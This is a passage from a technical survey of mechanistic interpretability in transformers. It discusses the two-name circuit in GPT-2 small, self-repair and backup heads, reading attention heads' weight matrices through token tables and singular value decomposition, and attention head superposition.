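should be small for every $K$. It was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes. When they searched for the most damaging sets, it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. The sets they found mixed heads from several classes, such as 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, and they could not explain them.

Minimality requires that removing each head has an effect once some set of other heads has been removed. Every head met this requirement, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. But an effect in either direction counts. With 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing the third name mover, 9.6, raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

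A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit. But it failed the completeness test much more easily, so a circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be incomplete. An average over all sentences also reveals little about the few that the model gets wrong, so *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) measures a circuit's agreement with the model separately on errors and on correct answers.

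The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should confuse it. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, and the model then wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of "John" instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

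The number of heads also depends on what researchers look for. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer, by swapping in those heads' outputs from another sentence and measuring how often the swap succeeded. Three heads were enough in GPT-2 small, and two were enough in each of five other models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in random seed. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, so the number of heads that carry the answer can't be inferred from good performance on the task. These small sets don't replace the 26-head circuit, which also includes the heads that work out which name to choose.

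### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads made up for the loss. They labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers", using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble the regular name movers.

This makes measured importance unreliable. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later head B adds 3 minus whatever A added, so B normally adds nothing. If only A is removed, B adds 3 and the total stays at 3. If only B is removed, the total also stays at 3, because B was adding nothing. Both heads look irrelevant when tested one at a time, but removing both reduces the total to zero.

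The real heads behave somewhat like this. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a logit difference of 2.57 on their prompts. Removing the three name movers reduced it only to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution grew from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response made up for some of the loss.

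Gong and colleagues find backup heads by measuring the effect of removing each head before and after removing the name movers, then ranking heads by how much that effect increases. This method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The best of the scores they computed on the intact model does so about 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. They also prove that a completely dormant backup head and an irrelevant head can get the same value on every score computed on the intact model.

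In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. This was evidence against Wang and colleagues' earlier guess that models learn to compensate because of dropout. A layer's direct effect on the predicted token's logit was often larger than the drop in that logit when the layer was removed. If removing a layer also broke later ones, one would expect the drop to be larger than the direct effect.

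*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the finding to single heads on ordinary text, across several model families. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

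Some of the repair happens without backup heads. Removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, so layer normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything else. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. They also saw the backup name movers move names in more general text, which suggests that "backup" describes their role in one task rather than a separate kind of head.

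The negative name movers also contribute to self-repair. They attend less to the right name when the name movers are removed, and so suppress it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether ablation switches anything on. They vary the signal from an earlier part by degrees and find that a later part's contribution often follows a straight line:

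$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer favours either answer, and −1 when it favours the wrong answer as strongly as it originally favoured the right one. Head B in the example fits with $\text{own} = 3$ and $\gamma = -3$. Removing A changes B's input but not its rule. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with negative $\gamma$ a counterweight. In the two-name circuit, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

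Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, but their figure of 0.57 before any removal fits better with heads that were already active. However, three of the ten heads did not fit the line, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation because their results on ordinary text were noisy. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the response should be visible in the weights without any ablation. They found some evidence for this in four larger models judging whether statements were true. The response tended to be stronger when the direction one part writes more closely matched the directions another part reads, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82.

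Self-repair is less of a problem for finding a circuit than for measuring how much each head contributes. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they usually stand out even when their contributions are greatly underestimated. Heads near the cut-off can still be misclassified.

### What the circuit leaves out about its weights

The 26 heads contain 5,111,808 weights (196,608 each), or 18% of all the attention weights in GPT-2 small. They don't include the first MLP layer, which has another 4.7 million weights, even though removing that layer makes the model favour the wrong name.

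The name movers are among the best-understood heads in the circuit, but the explanation of them does not extend to their weights. Wang and colleagues used path patching to show that the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries. Path patching replaces all 64 numbers of a query together, so it does not identify which directions of the residual stream $W_Q$ reads.

They did establish what kind of information arrives. By patching in S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences, they separated a signal about which name occurred twice from a signal about where it first stood. The logit difference was roughly

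$$2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok},$$

where each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{tok}$ is 0 when the name is unrelated. Position therefore matters more than identity. Patching from sentences with longer openings, where both mentions of "John" come later but stay the same distance apart, had almost no effect, so the position signal seems to be relative. How the model encodes either signal remained an open question.

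Even less is known about the keys. Wang and colleagues did not trace them, reasoning that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. The S-inhibition heads explain why "John" loses attention, but not why a name attracts more attention than "store" or "drink". Explaining that would require finding the directions in $W_{QK}$ that produce a high score when the query at "to" is paired with the key of a name.

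The OV circuit can be tested more directly. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's $W_{OV}$ and then by the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that the weights copy names, but it does not show how many of the 64 directions copying uses, or whether any of the weights are unused.

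The model may also use some of those weights on other kinds of text. On repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the name movers, backups and negative name movers write along the direction of the next token's logit, even though the sequences need not contain any names. Induction heads normally help the model continue a repeated sequence, but in this circuit they supply position information, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how. Other heads may also share the job that a label such as "name mover" describes.

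Patching more heads would not fill these gaps. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that activation patching helps find where a signal takes effect while the model runs, but that place may only route or combine the signal. Wang and colleagues report that they ran out of time to test whether the duplicate token heads' QK matrices detect matching tokens, whether those heads' OV matrices copy position information, and whether the induction heads' weights support the mechanism attributed to them.

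## Reading a head's weight matrices

Wang and colleagues checked that the name movers copy names by multiplying through their OV circuits and the unembedding matrix. The same multiplication can cover the whole vocabulary at once, without prompts or training. Elhage and colleagues used it to read the heads of small transformers with no MLP layers.

### Tables from token to token

In a one-layer model of this kind, the OV table $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ has a column for each token the head might attend to and a row for each token the model might predict next. If the head puts all its attention on one token, that token's column lists what the head adds to every logit. The QK table $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ has a row for each token at the receiving position and a column for each token at the supplying position. Its entries are attention scores, which are comparable only within a row.

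Together the two tables describe patterns of three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams: an earlier token, the current token, and a next token whose logit changes. In one pattern, the earlier token is "Israel", the current token is "K", and the logit of "nes" goes up. "K" and "nes" are the start of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

The tables also explain some of the model's mistakes. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at" and so helps the model complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK table relates the earlier token only to the current one, and the OV table relates it only to the predicted one. The head therefore also raises the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

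Most heads in the one-layer models mainly copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. To detect copying without reading billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues looked at the eigenvalues of the OV table. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue means roughly that a group of tokens raise one another's logits. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones, so mostly positive eigenvalues suggest copying. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copied to a significant degree, which agreed with reading the tables by hand.

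Positive eigenvalues do not guarantee copying, however. In a vocabulary of two tokens, the OV table

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal, here 3, so they show only that tokens raise their own logits on average.

Elhage and colleagues compare reading a one-layer model this way to reading the weights of a giant linear regression. Every number has a clear meaning and the algorithm is no longer a mystery, but there are far too many numbers for anyone to keep in mind.

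### How two heads form an induction head

In a deeper model, the stream at each position also contains what earlier heads wrote there, so a table for bare tokens no longer covers everything a head responds to. Induction heads show how the analysis can continue. If a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again, an induction head at the second "Mary" attends to "Smith" and raises the logit for "Smith".

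As in the two-name circuit, this relies on a previous token head. At "Smith", that head writes $W_{OV}^{prev}\, x_{Mary}$ into the stream. The induction head reads this when it computes the key for "Smith", which adds the following term to the attention score:

$$x_{Mary}^\top\, W_{QK}^{ind}\, W_{OV}^{prev}\, x_{Mary}.$$

If the product $W_{QK}^{ind} W_{OV}^{prev}$ gives a high score whenever the tokens on its two sides are the same, the induction head will attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. Its OV circuit then copies the attended token. The matching rule depends on both the previous-token head and the induction head, so examining either head's matrices alone would miss it.

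Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head changes the later head's keys. They measure its strength by

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{ind}\, W_{OV}^{prev} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{ind} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{prev} \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when one head writes along directions that the other reads strongly. Similar scores measure Q-composition, in which the earlier head changes the queries, and V-composition, in which it changes the values. In V-composition the two heads act like one head that moves information in two steps, with the OV matrix $W_{OV}^{later} W_{OV}^{earlier}$.

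A high score shows that two heads are connected but not what information passes between them. Elhage and colleagues therefore expanded the product into a token table and checked its eigenvalues. For the induction heads of a two-layer model, both the QK and OV tables had strongly positive eigenvalues, which indicate matching in the QK table and copying in the OV table. The heads also worked on random token sequences repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics could not have helped.

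The first version of this analysis contained a bug. The code reordered matrix products to save time, which preserves their eigenvalues but not their Frobenius norms. The corrected scores still show K-composition with the previous token head. They also show that two of the induction heads rely on another head that attends to the last several tokens, so the simple two-head mechanism is only part of how those induction heads work.

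### Copy suppression in head 10.7

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small is one of the negative name movers in the two-name circuit. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues used the head's weights as evidence to explain its role across ordinary text. As far as they knew, this was the most comprehensive account of a language model component at the time.

McDougall and colleagues give the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier parts of the model predict "love", which has already appeared. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. They sampled from the 5% of predictions on which the head had the greatest effect, and 80% of the sample followed this pattern.

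McDougall and colleagues then built token tables for the head, using the first MLP layer's output, written $\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$, instead of the original embedding to represent the attended token. They did this because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, and the first MLP layer's output seems to replace the original embedding. Subtracting the original embedding from the stream after that layer even reduced the loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

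The OV table is $W_U W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten tokens whose logits fall most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "that". The result also holds fairly well in real text, where a token that received at least 10% of the head's attention was among the ten most suppressed tokens 78.24% of the time.

For the QK table, the query has to represent a predicted token instead of the current one, so McDougall and colleagues used the predicted token's unembedding vector, the direction in the stream that raises its logit. In the resulting table, $W_U W_{QK}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$, the predicted token has the highest score in its own row for 95.72% of the vocabulary. The match was much weaker when the query represented the current token, which suggests that the head wasn't simply matching identical tokens because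 the embedding and unembedding matrices are the same.

To measure how much of the head's effect this accounts for, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else. They kept only the part of the output that lowers the attended token's logit, and only for the 5% of tokens in the text that the model most strongly predicts at that point. They then compared the KL divergence this caused with the KL divergence from replacing the head's direct output with its average:

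$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{restricted head}}}{\bar D_{\text{average output}}}.$$

The result was 76.9%, but other versions of the test give different figures.

| What the test keeps | Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression of the attended token | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Attention to strongly predicted tokens | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Both | KL divergence | 76.9% |
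| Both | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Both | Absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from unembedding directions | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted corrections | KL divergence | 61% |

The 95.2% figure comes from a test that keeps the head's real attention weights on strongly predicted tokens, so it shows that those tokens matter but not why the head attends to them. The 25% figure comes from recomputing the attention scores using only the predicted token's unembedding direction, which is the mechanism the QK table suggests. Raising that figure to 61% required adding the directions of related words, such as plurals, and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary.

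So something else in the query must also matter. In the two-name task, the name movers' output has a part along the right name's unembedding direction and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part affects head 10.7's attention slightly more, and McDougall and colleagues are not sure what it represents. Their account therefore explains well what the head writes, but less well how its weights determine where it attends.

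The weights also help explain self-repair. McDougall and colleagues multiplied the name movers' OV matrices by the QK matrices of later heads. The products showed that when a name mover copies a name, backup heads attend less to that name and negative heads attend more. Removing the name movers reverses both effects, which favours the right name.

### Why single entries of the query and key matrices have no fixed meaning

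The tables use the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ because the separate matrices are partly arbitrary. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_Q$ by $A W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $A^{-\top} W_K$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$, leaves every score unchanged:

$$(A W_Q)^\top (A^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top A^\top A^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

For example, take

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

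The new matrices are

$$A W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^{-\top} W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and both pairs have the product

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the stream is $(1, 1)$ at the receiving position and $(2, 1)$ at the supplying position, the original query is $(3, 1)$ and the original key is $(2, 3)$, so their dot product is 9. The new query $(4, 1)$ and the new key $(2, 1)$ also have a dot product of 9, even though the bottom-left entry of $W_K$ has changed from 1 to 0. An explanation of the head based on that entry would therefore describe an accident of how training stored the head.

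The sizes of queries and keys are arbitrary as well. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying $W_Q$ by a constant and dividing $W_K$ by it leaves the scores unchanged but makes one matrix's gradient larger and the other's smaller. This rescaling can therefore change a ranking of heads by gradient size without changing the model's behaviour.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that angles between keys have the same problem. Some systems save memory by discarding stored keys that have high cosine similarity to others. Such a system can discard different keys for two sets of weights that compute exactly the same function. Yao and colleagues suggest instead comparing keys by how much the attention scores would change, on average, if one key replaced the other. This comparison gives the same result for any $A$.

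The corresponding freedom to change basis between $W_V$ and $W_O$ does not depend on how the model represents position. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that in models with grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one set of keys and values, the heads in a group must also use the same change of basis.

Rotary position embeddings, which many newer models use, reduce the freedom in the queries and keys. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the stream, but a rotary model rotates each query and key by angles that depend on position. It does this separately in pairs of coordinates, each with its own speed of rotation. If the rotation for relative position $\tau$ is $R(\tau)$, the score becomes

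$$x_q^\top W_Q^\top R(\tau)\, W_K\, x_k.$$

The change of basis now leaves the scores unchanged only if $A^\top R(\tau) A^{-\top} = R(\tau)$ for every $\tau$, that is, only if $A$ commutes with all the rotations. The $A$ in the example does not commute with them. For a 90-degree rotation between the query and the key, the original matrices give a score of −7 and the new ones give −2.

If the rotation speeds all differ, the matrices that commute with the rotations are those that rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately. In a head with 64 internal dimensions, this leaves 64 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096. *Power law graph attention* (2026) credits earlier work on rotary attention with establishing this restriction. Each pair of coordinates has a fixed role because it corresponds to one rotation speed, but the individual entries have no fixed meaning, since they can change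 as the pair rotates.

A rotary head therefore has a different QK matrix for each relative position. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much these matrices vary. The measure, called $\rho$, averages the size of the change from the unrotated matrix over a range of distances:

$$\rho = \text{average over } \Delta \text{ of } \frac{\lVert W_Q^\top [R(\Delta) - I]\, W_K \rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K \rVert_F^2}.$$

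A head with $\rho = 0$ gives the same score at every distance tested. Induction heads match tokens wherever they occur, and they tended to have low $\rho$ in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation between $\rho$ and how strongly a head behaved like an induction head ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. However, the ten strongest induction heads in the 7-billion-parameter model were spread across the 30% of heads with the lowest $\rho$, so $\rho$ can narrow the search for induction heads but can't identify them on its own.

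Even the product $W_{QK}$ is not fully determined by the head's behaviour. For example, part of it can add the same amount to all the scores for one query, which leaves the attention pattern unchanged. Bento acknowledges that these additions can change $\rho$, but expects weight decay during training to keep them small.

### Splitting a head by singular value decomposition

The next step is to divide a head's product matrices into smaller pieces. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way of choosing one split into rank-one pieces from the many that are possible. It writes a matrix as

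$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and so are the $u_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are never negative and run from largest to smallest. If no two of them are equal, the pieces are unique. The tutorial *six and a half intuitions for svd* recommends the method for heads because their product matrices are large but have low rank.

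For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first piece reads the sum of the two input coordinates and writes along $(1, 3)$. The second reads their difference and writes along $(3, -1)$. Their singular values are about 6.71 and 2.24, so the first piece accounts for 90% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

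Applied to the QK matrix of a head in GPT-2 small, SVD splits an attention score into at most 64 terms:

$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\, (u_i^\top x_q)(v_i^\top x_k).$$

Each term is large when the receiving position has a large component along one direction and the supplying position has a large component along another. The method starts from the product, so it gives the same terms regardless of which $A$ training produced.

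### What researchers found along singular vectors

Millidge and Black (2022) found that the singular vectors of transformer weights often corresponded to interpretable features, according to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024). A researcher can read a singular vector by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and looking at which tokens score highest. In a response to their post, Brown reported similar results for an image model. In both the transformers and the image model, the direction with the largest singular value was systematically less interpretable than others. In the image model, it often represented a texture that many classes share, such as fur or hair.

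In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues (2024) used SVD to find connections between heads. The composition score works in small models but is extremely noisy in larger ones, so they calculated it separately for each singular component of a head's matrix. Patching had shown that duplicate token head 3.0 and the S-inhibition heads work together in GPT-2 small. The decomposition showed that head 3.0 affects the values of the S-inhibition heads mainly through two components, which score far higher than any others.

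A few of the 64 terms often make up most of an attention score. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) kept only the directions behind those terms and calculated how much each earlier head had written along them. They started from name movers 9.9 and 10.0 and identified S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, which Wang and colleagues had found by patching. When Franco and Crovella used the whole residual stream instead, many heads scored highly and the known connections were not apparent. The method needs activations from a prompt, but no ablation or corrupted prompt.

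A head may also do several jobs along different singular vectors. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, gave every singular component of the heads and MLP matrices an adjustable multiplier $m_i$ between 0 and 1. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the multipliers, minimising

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i,$$

where $P$ is the original model's output distribution and $P_m$ is the distribution with the multipliers in place. The first term favours keeping the model's predictions the same, and the second favours small multipliers.

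On the two-name task, only a small subset of the name movers' directions contributed meaningfully, and a single name mover had several overlapping functions. On a task about gendered pronouns, some directions consistently affected the logits of "he" and "she", and rescaling those directions changed the predictions. These results partly answer how many of a name mover's 64 directions are involved in copying. But the multipliers depend on the task's prompts, so a direction with a multiplier of zero may still have an effect on other text. Some directions were also hard to interpret.

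*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies the same approach to MLP layers. It splits their weight matrices into rank-one parts, without training a separate model to imitate the layer, and reports that the parts are interpretable.

### When singular vectors match features

All these methods assume that singular vectors correspond to features the model uses. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked when this should be true. They trained a toy model that represents 20 features in 10 dimensions. Its one attention head had to attend whenever the query token contained one particular feature and the key token contained another. After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value, and the two singular vectors for that value lined up with the two features.

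When the head had to recognise 20 pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions, all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors. The features in those pairs had also become perpendicular to one another during training, which the match required because singular vectors are always perpendicular.

Franco and colleagues also proved what happens when a head has to recognise only one pair. If the columns of $X$ are all the features that occur in query tokens and $x_1$ is the one the head looks for, the query-side singular vector satisfies

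$$u_1 \propto (X X^\top)^{-1} x_1.$$

The singular vector matches the feature exactly if the features are spread evenly in all directions, because $XX^\top$ then only rescales $x_1$. Otherwise it can point in a different direction. Suppose query tokens contain two features, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The formula gives a singular vector along $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is 37 degrees away from $x_1$ and perpendicular to $x_2$. This lets the head detect the first feature without responding to the second, but a researcher who took the singular vector to be the first feature would be wrong about how the model represents that feature.

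Researchers cannot observe the true features in language models, so Franco and colleagues tested an indirect prediction. If singular vectors match features, a few terms should account for most of an attention score. They found this pattern in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. This result supports the match but does not prove it, since the same pattern could arise if the stream were always large along a few directions for some other reason.

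### Where singular vectors mislead

Real features need not be perpendicular. Suppose an OV circuit copies the two features from the last example, each with strength 1:

$$W = x_1 x_1^\top + x_2 x_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix's singular vectors lie along $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, neither of which is a feature, with singular values of 1.6 and 0.4. The decomposition reproduces the matrix exactly, but it describes a strong operation on the sum and a weak one on the difference. Two equal copying operations are a simpler description.

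If the two features were perpendicular, the singular values would be equal and SVD would not determine the directions, because any two perpendicular directions in the plane would work equally well. This is a particular problem for copying heads, which may treat many tokens about equally.

A head in GPT-2 small also has at most 64 singular directions in each product matrix, however many features it handles. Head 10.7 suppresses about 42,500 different tokens by the top-ten measure, so most of those tokens can't have a direction of their own. Each singular vector must combine many of them, and the combination may not correspond to any concept. Some newer methods avoid this limit by splitting a weight matrix into more parts than its rank.

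SVD also does not depend on which inputs occur. A piece with a large singular value does nothing if the stream never points along the direction it reads. Discarding the small singular values is risky, because a piece with a small one can dominate a score if the stream is very large along its directions. *Small Singular Values Matter* compared the singular values of trained transformers with those expected from random matrices, and found clear differences among the smallest values as well as the largest. Where the values differed from the random pattern, the singular vectors overlapped considerably with the directions in which the model's activations vary most.

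## Computations that do not fit inside one head

Singular value decomposition can split a head into smaller pieces, but it can't join pieces from different heads. It therefore suits models in which each computation sits inside a single head. In real models, a head may perform several unrelated computations, which makes it polysemantic, or a computation may be spread across several heads, so that no single head's matrices explain it.

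In the strict sense, attention head superposition means that a group of heads performs more computations than it has heads, with the computations overlapping across the group. A computation can be spread over several heads without being in superposition. If two heads each write half of the signal for "Mary", for example, there are still more heads than computations.

A single head that does three jobs is not necessarily a case of superposition. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) points out that a head's output has many dimensions. The head can write the result of each job along a different direction, so later layers can read each result separately. An MLP neuron writes along only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies.

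### Heads with several jobs

*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* reported a head that did different things in different parts of the same prompt. Researchers later sorted about 5 million rows of attention weights from this head, 1.4, using 5,000 prompts from the model's training data. They then wrote prompts for three of its apparent functions. At the position where the head should perform the function, they made it attend only to the beginning-of-text token.

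| Job | Prompts | Right token ranked first, intact head | Right token ranked first, disabled head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% |
| Attending to a deeper indentation in code | 50 | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to recent tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% |

Disabling the head at other positions had little effect, so the model uses the head for all three jobs. The researchers made no real progress in explaining how its weights combine them.

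Such heads may be the norm. Researchers who examined every head in GPT-2 small estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. They looked only at the ten most prominent learned features per head, and they warn that this isn't enough to prove that a given head has only one role.

Luger and colleagues describe an early attention head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, that clearly does three jobs. Earlier work had studied this head because it helps compute the width of a line of text, for which it attends from one newline to a previous one. On ordinary text it also joins split words, attending from "ability" back to "interpret", and split years, attending from "776" back to "1" in 1776. The queries, keys and outputs for the three jobs form separate clusters. Knowing that the head joins split years did not reveal the exact rule, however. When Luger and colleagues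 tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not seen in its attention patterns.

It can also be hard to tell whether a head has many jobs or one general job. Another head in Haiku 3.5 picks out the right option in multiple-choice questions, and also handles sentiment classification and dialogue. Different features are active in each case. The "correct answer" feature and other features that mark content as relevant are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Its OV circuit always copies whatever the head attends to. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general job, though they checked only a handful of examples. When they analyzed the weights of the head that joins up years in the same way, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

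### Toy models with more computations than heads

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random token sequences in which certain skip-trigrams occurred unusually often. They chose skip-trigrams that a single head mixes up, like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A head that attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at" makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely in each case. When the data contained more of these incompatible skip-trigrams than the model had heads, each one was spread over at least two heads, and the researchers interpreted this as superposition.

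They did not understand the model's algorithm until they studied a version with two heads, which they explained in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023). Two heads turned out to be enough for a large number of these skip-trigrams, with no error at all:

| Earlier text | Current token | Head 0 | Head 1 | Effect on token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains 0 | 1 | Attends to 1 and raises 4 | Attends to 0 and writes nothing | Raised |
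| Does not contain 0 | 1 | Attends to 1 and raises 4 | Attends to 1 and lowers 4 equally | None |

Head 1's softmax selects between token 0 and the current token. If token 0 scores 10 higher than the current token, it receives 99.995% of the attention. If token 0 is absent, the current token receives all the attention. In trained models, the roles were split less cleanly between the heads, because each head performed both roles for some of the skip-trigrams.

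After this, Anthropic's researchers were no longer sure that "superposition" was the right word. Whether the example meets the strict definition depends on what counts as one computation. There are far more skip-trigrams than heads, but they all follow one rule, which two heads can carry out exactly.

A second toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), has more computations than heads by construction. The researchers generated five "true" heads, each with a random attention pattern $A^{(i)}$ and a fixed OV matrix $W_i$, and trained a model to imitate their combined output with two heads. The model learns two numbers for each true head, which form a vector $m_i$, and uses them to mix both the patterns and the OV matrices. Multiplying this out gives the output at position $q$ before a final ReLU:

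$$\sum_{i,j} (m_i \cdot m_j) \sum_k A^{(i)}_{qk} W_j\, x_k.$$

The terms with $i = j$ are the five correct computations. The others are errors, in which the model attends as one true head would but writes what another would. Five vectors in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to one another, so some errors are unavoidable. If the vectors had length 1 and were evenly spaced around a circle, the error terms would have weights of 0.31 and −0.81.

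The trained vectors formed a pattern that strongly resembled the arrangement of features in superposition. This tended to happen only when most entries of the OV matrices were zero, presumably because the errors then rarely coincide with the correct output. The example meets the strict definition, but the model is given finished attention patterns and mixes them directly, whereas a real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys and cannot have negative attention weights.

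### Learning units from what attention layers write

If heads are the wrong units, researchers can try to learn better ones from activations. The simplest way is to train a sparse autoencoder on an attention layer's output. The autoencoder rewrites the output as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set, and its training penalises both reconstruction error and the number of directions in use. Since the layer's output is a sum over heads and positions, so is the value that determines whether feature $f$ is active:

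$$w_f^\top \sum_h \sum_{k \le q} A^h_{qk}\, W_{OV}^h\, x_k,$$

where $w_f$ is the direction the autoencoder reads for that feature, and a constant and the final ReLU are omitted. A researcher can therefore see how much each head contributed, and from which token.

In models with up to 2 billion parameters, this method found features for induction and for short-range and long-range context. Some of these features receive contributions from several heads. The contributions vary from prompt to prompt, so a feature has no fixed set of heads. The autoencoder also takes the attention weights as given, so it cannot explain why a head attended where it did.

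In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues give each feature a fixed set of heads. Their multitoken transcoder computes features at each earlier position and moves them to the current one, using a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns for each feature. They trained versions with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, and many of the features had clean, interpretable attention patterns. To test whether features need several heads, they trained another version that limited each feature to one head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error, and those features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

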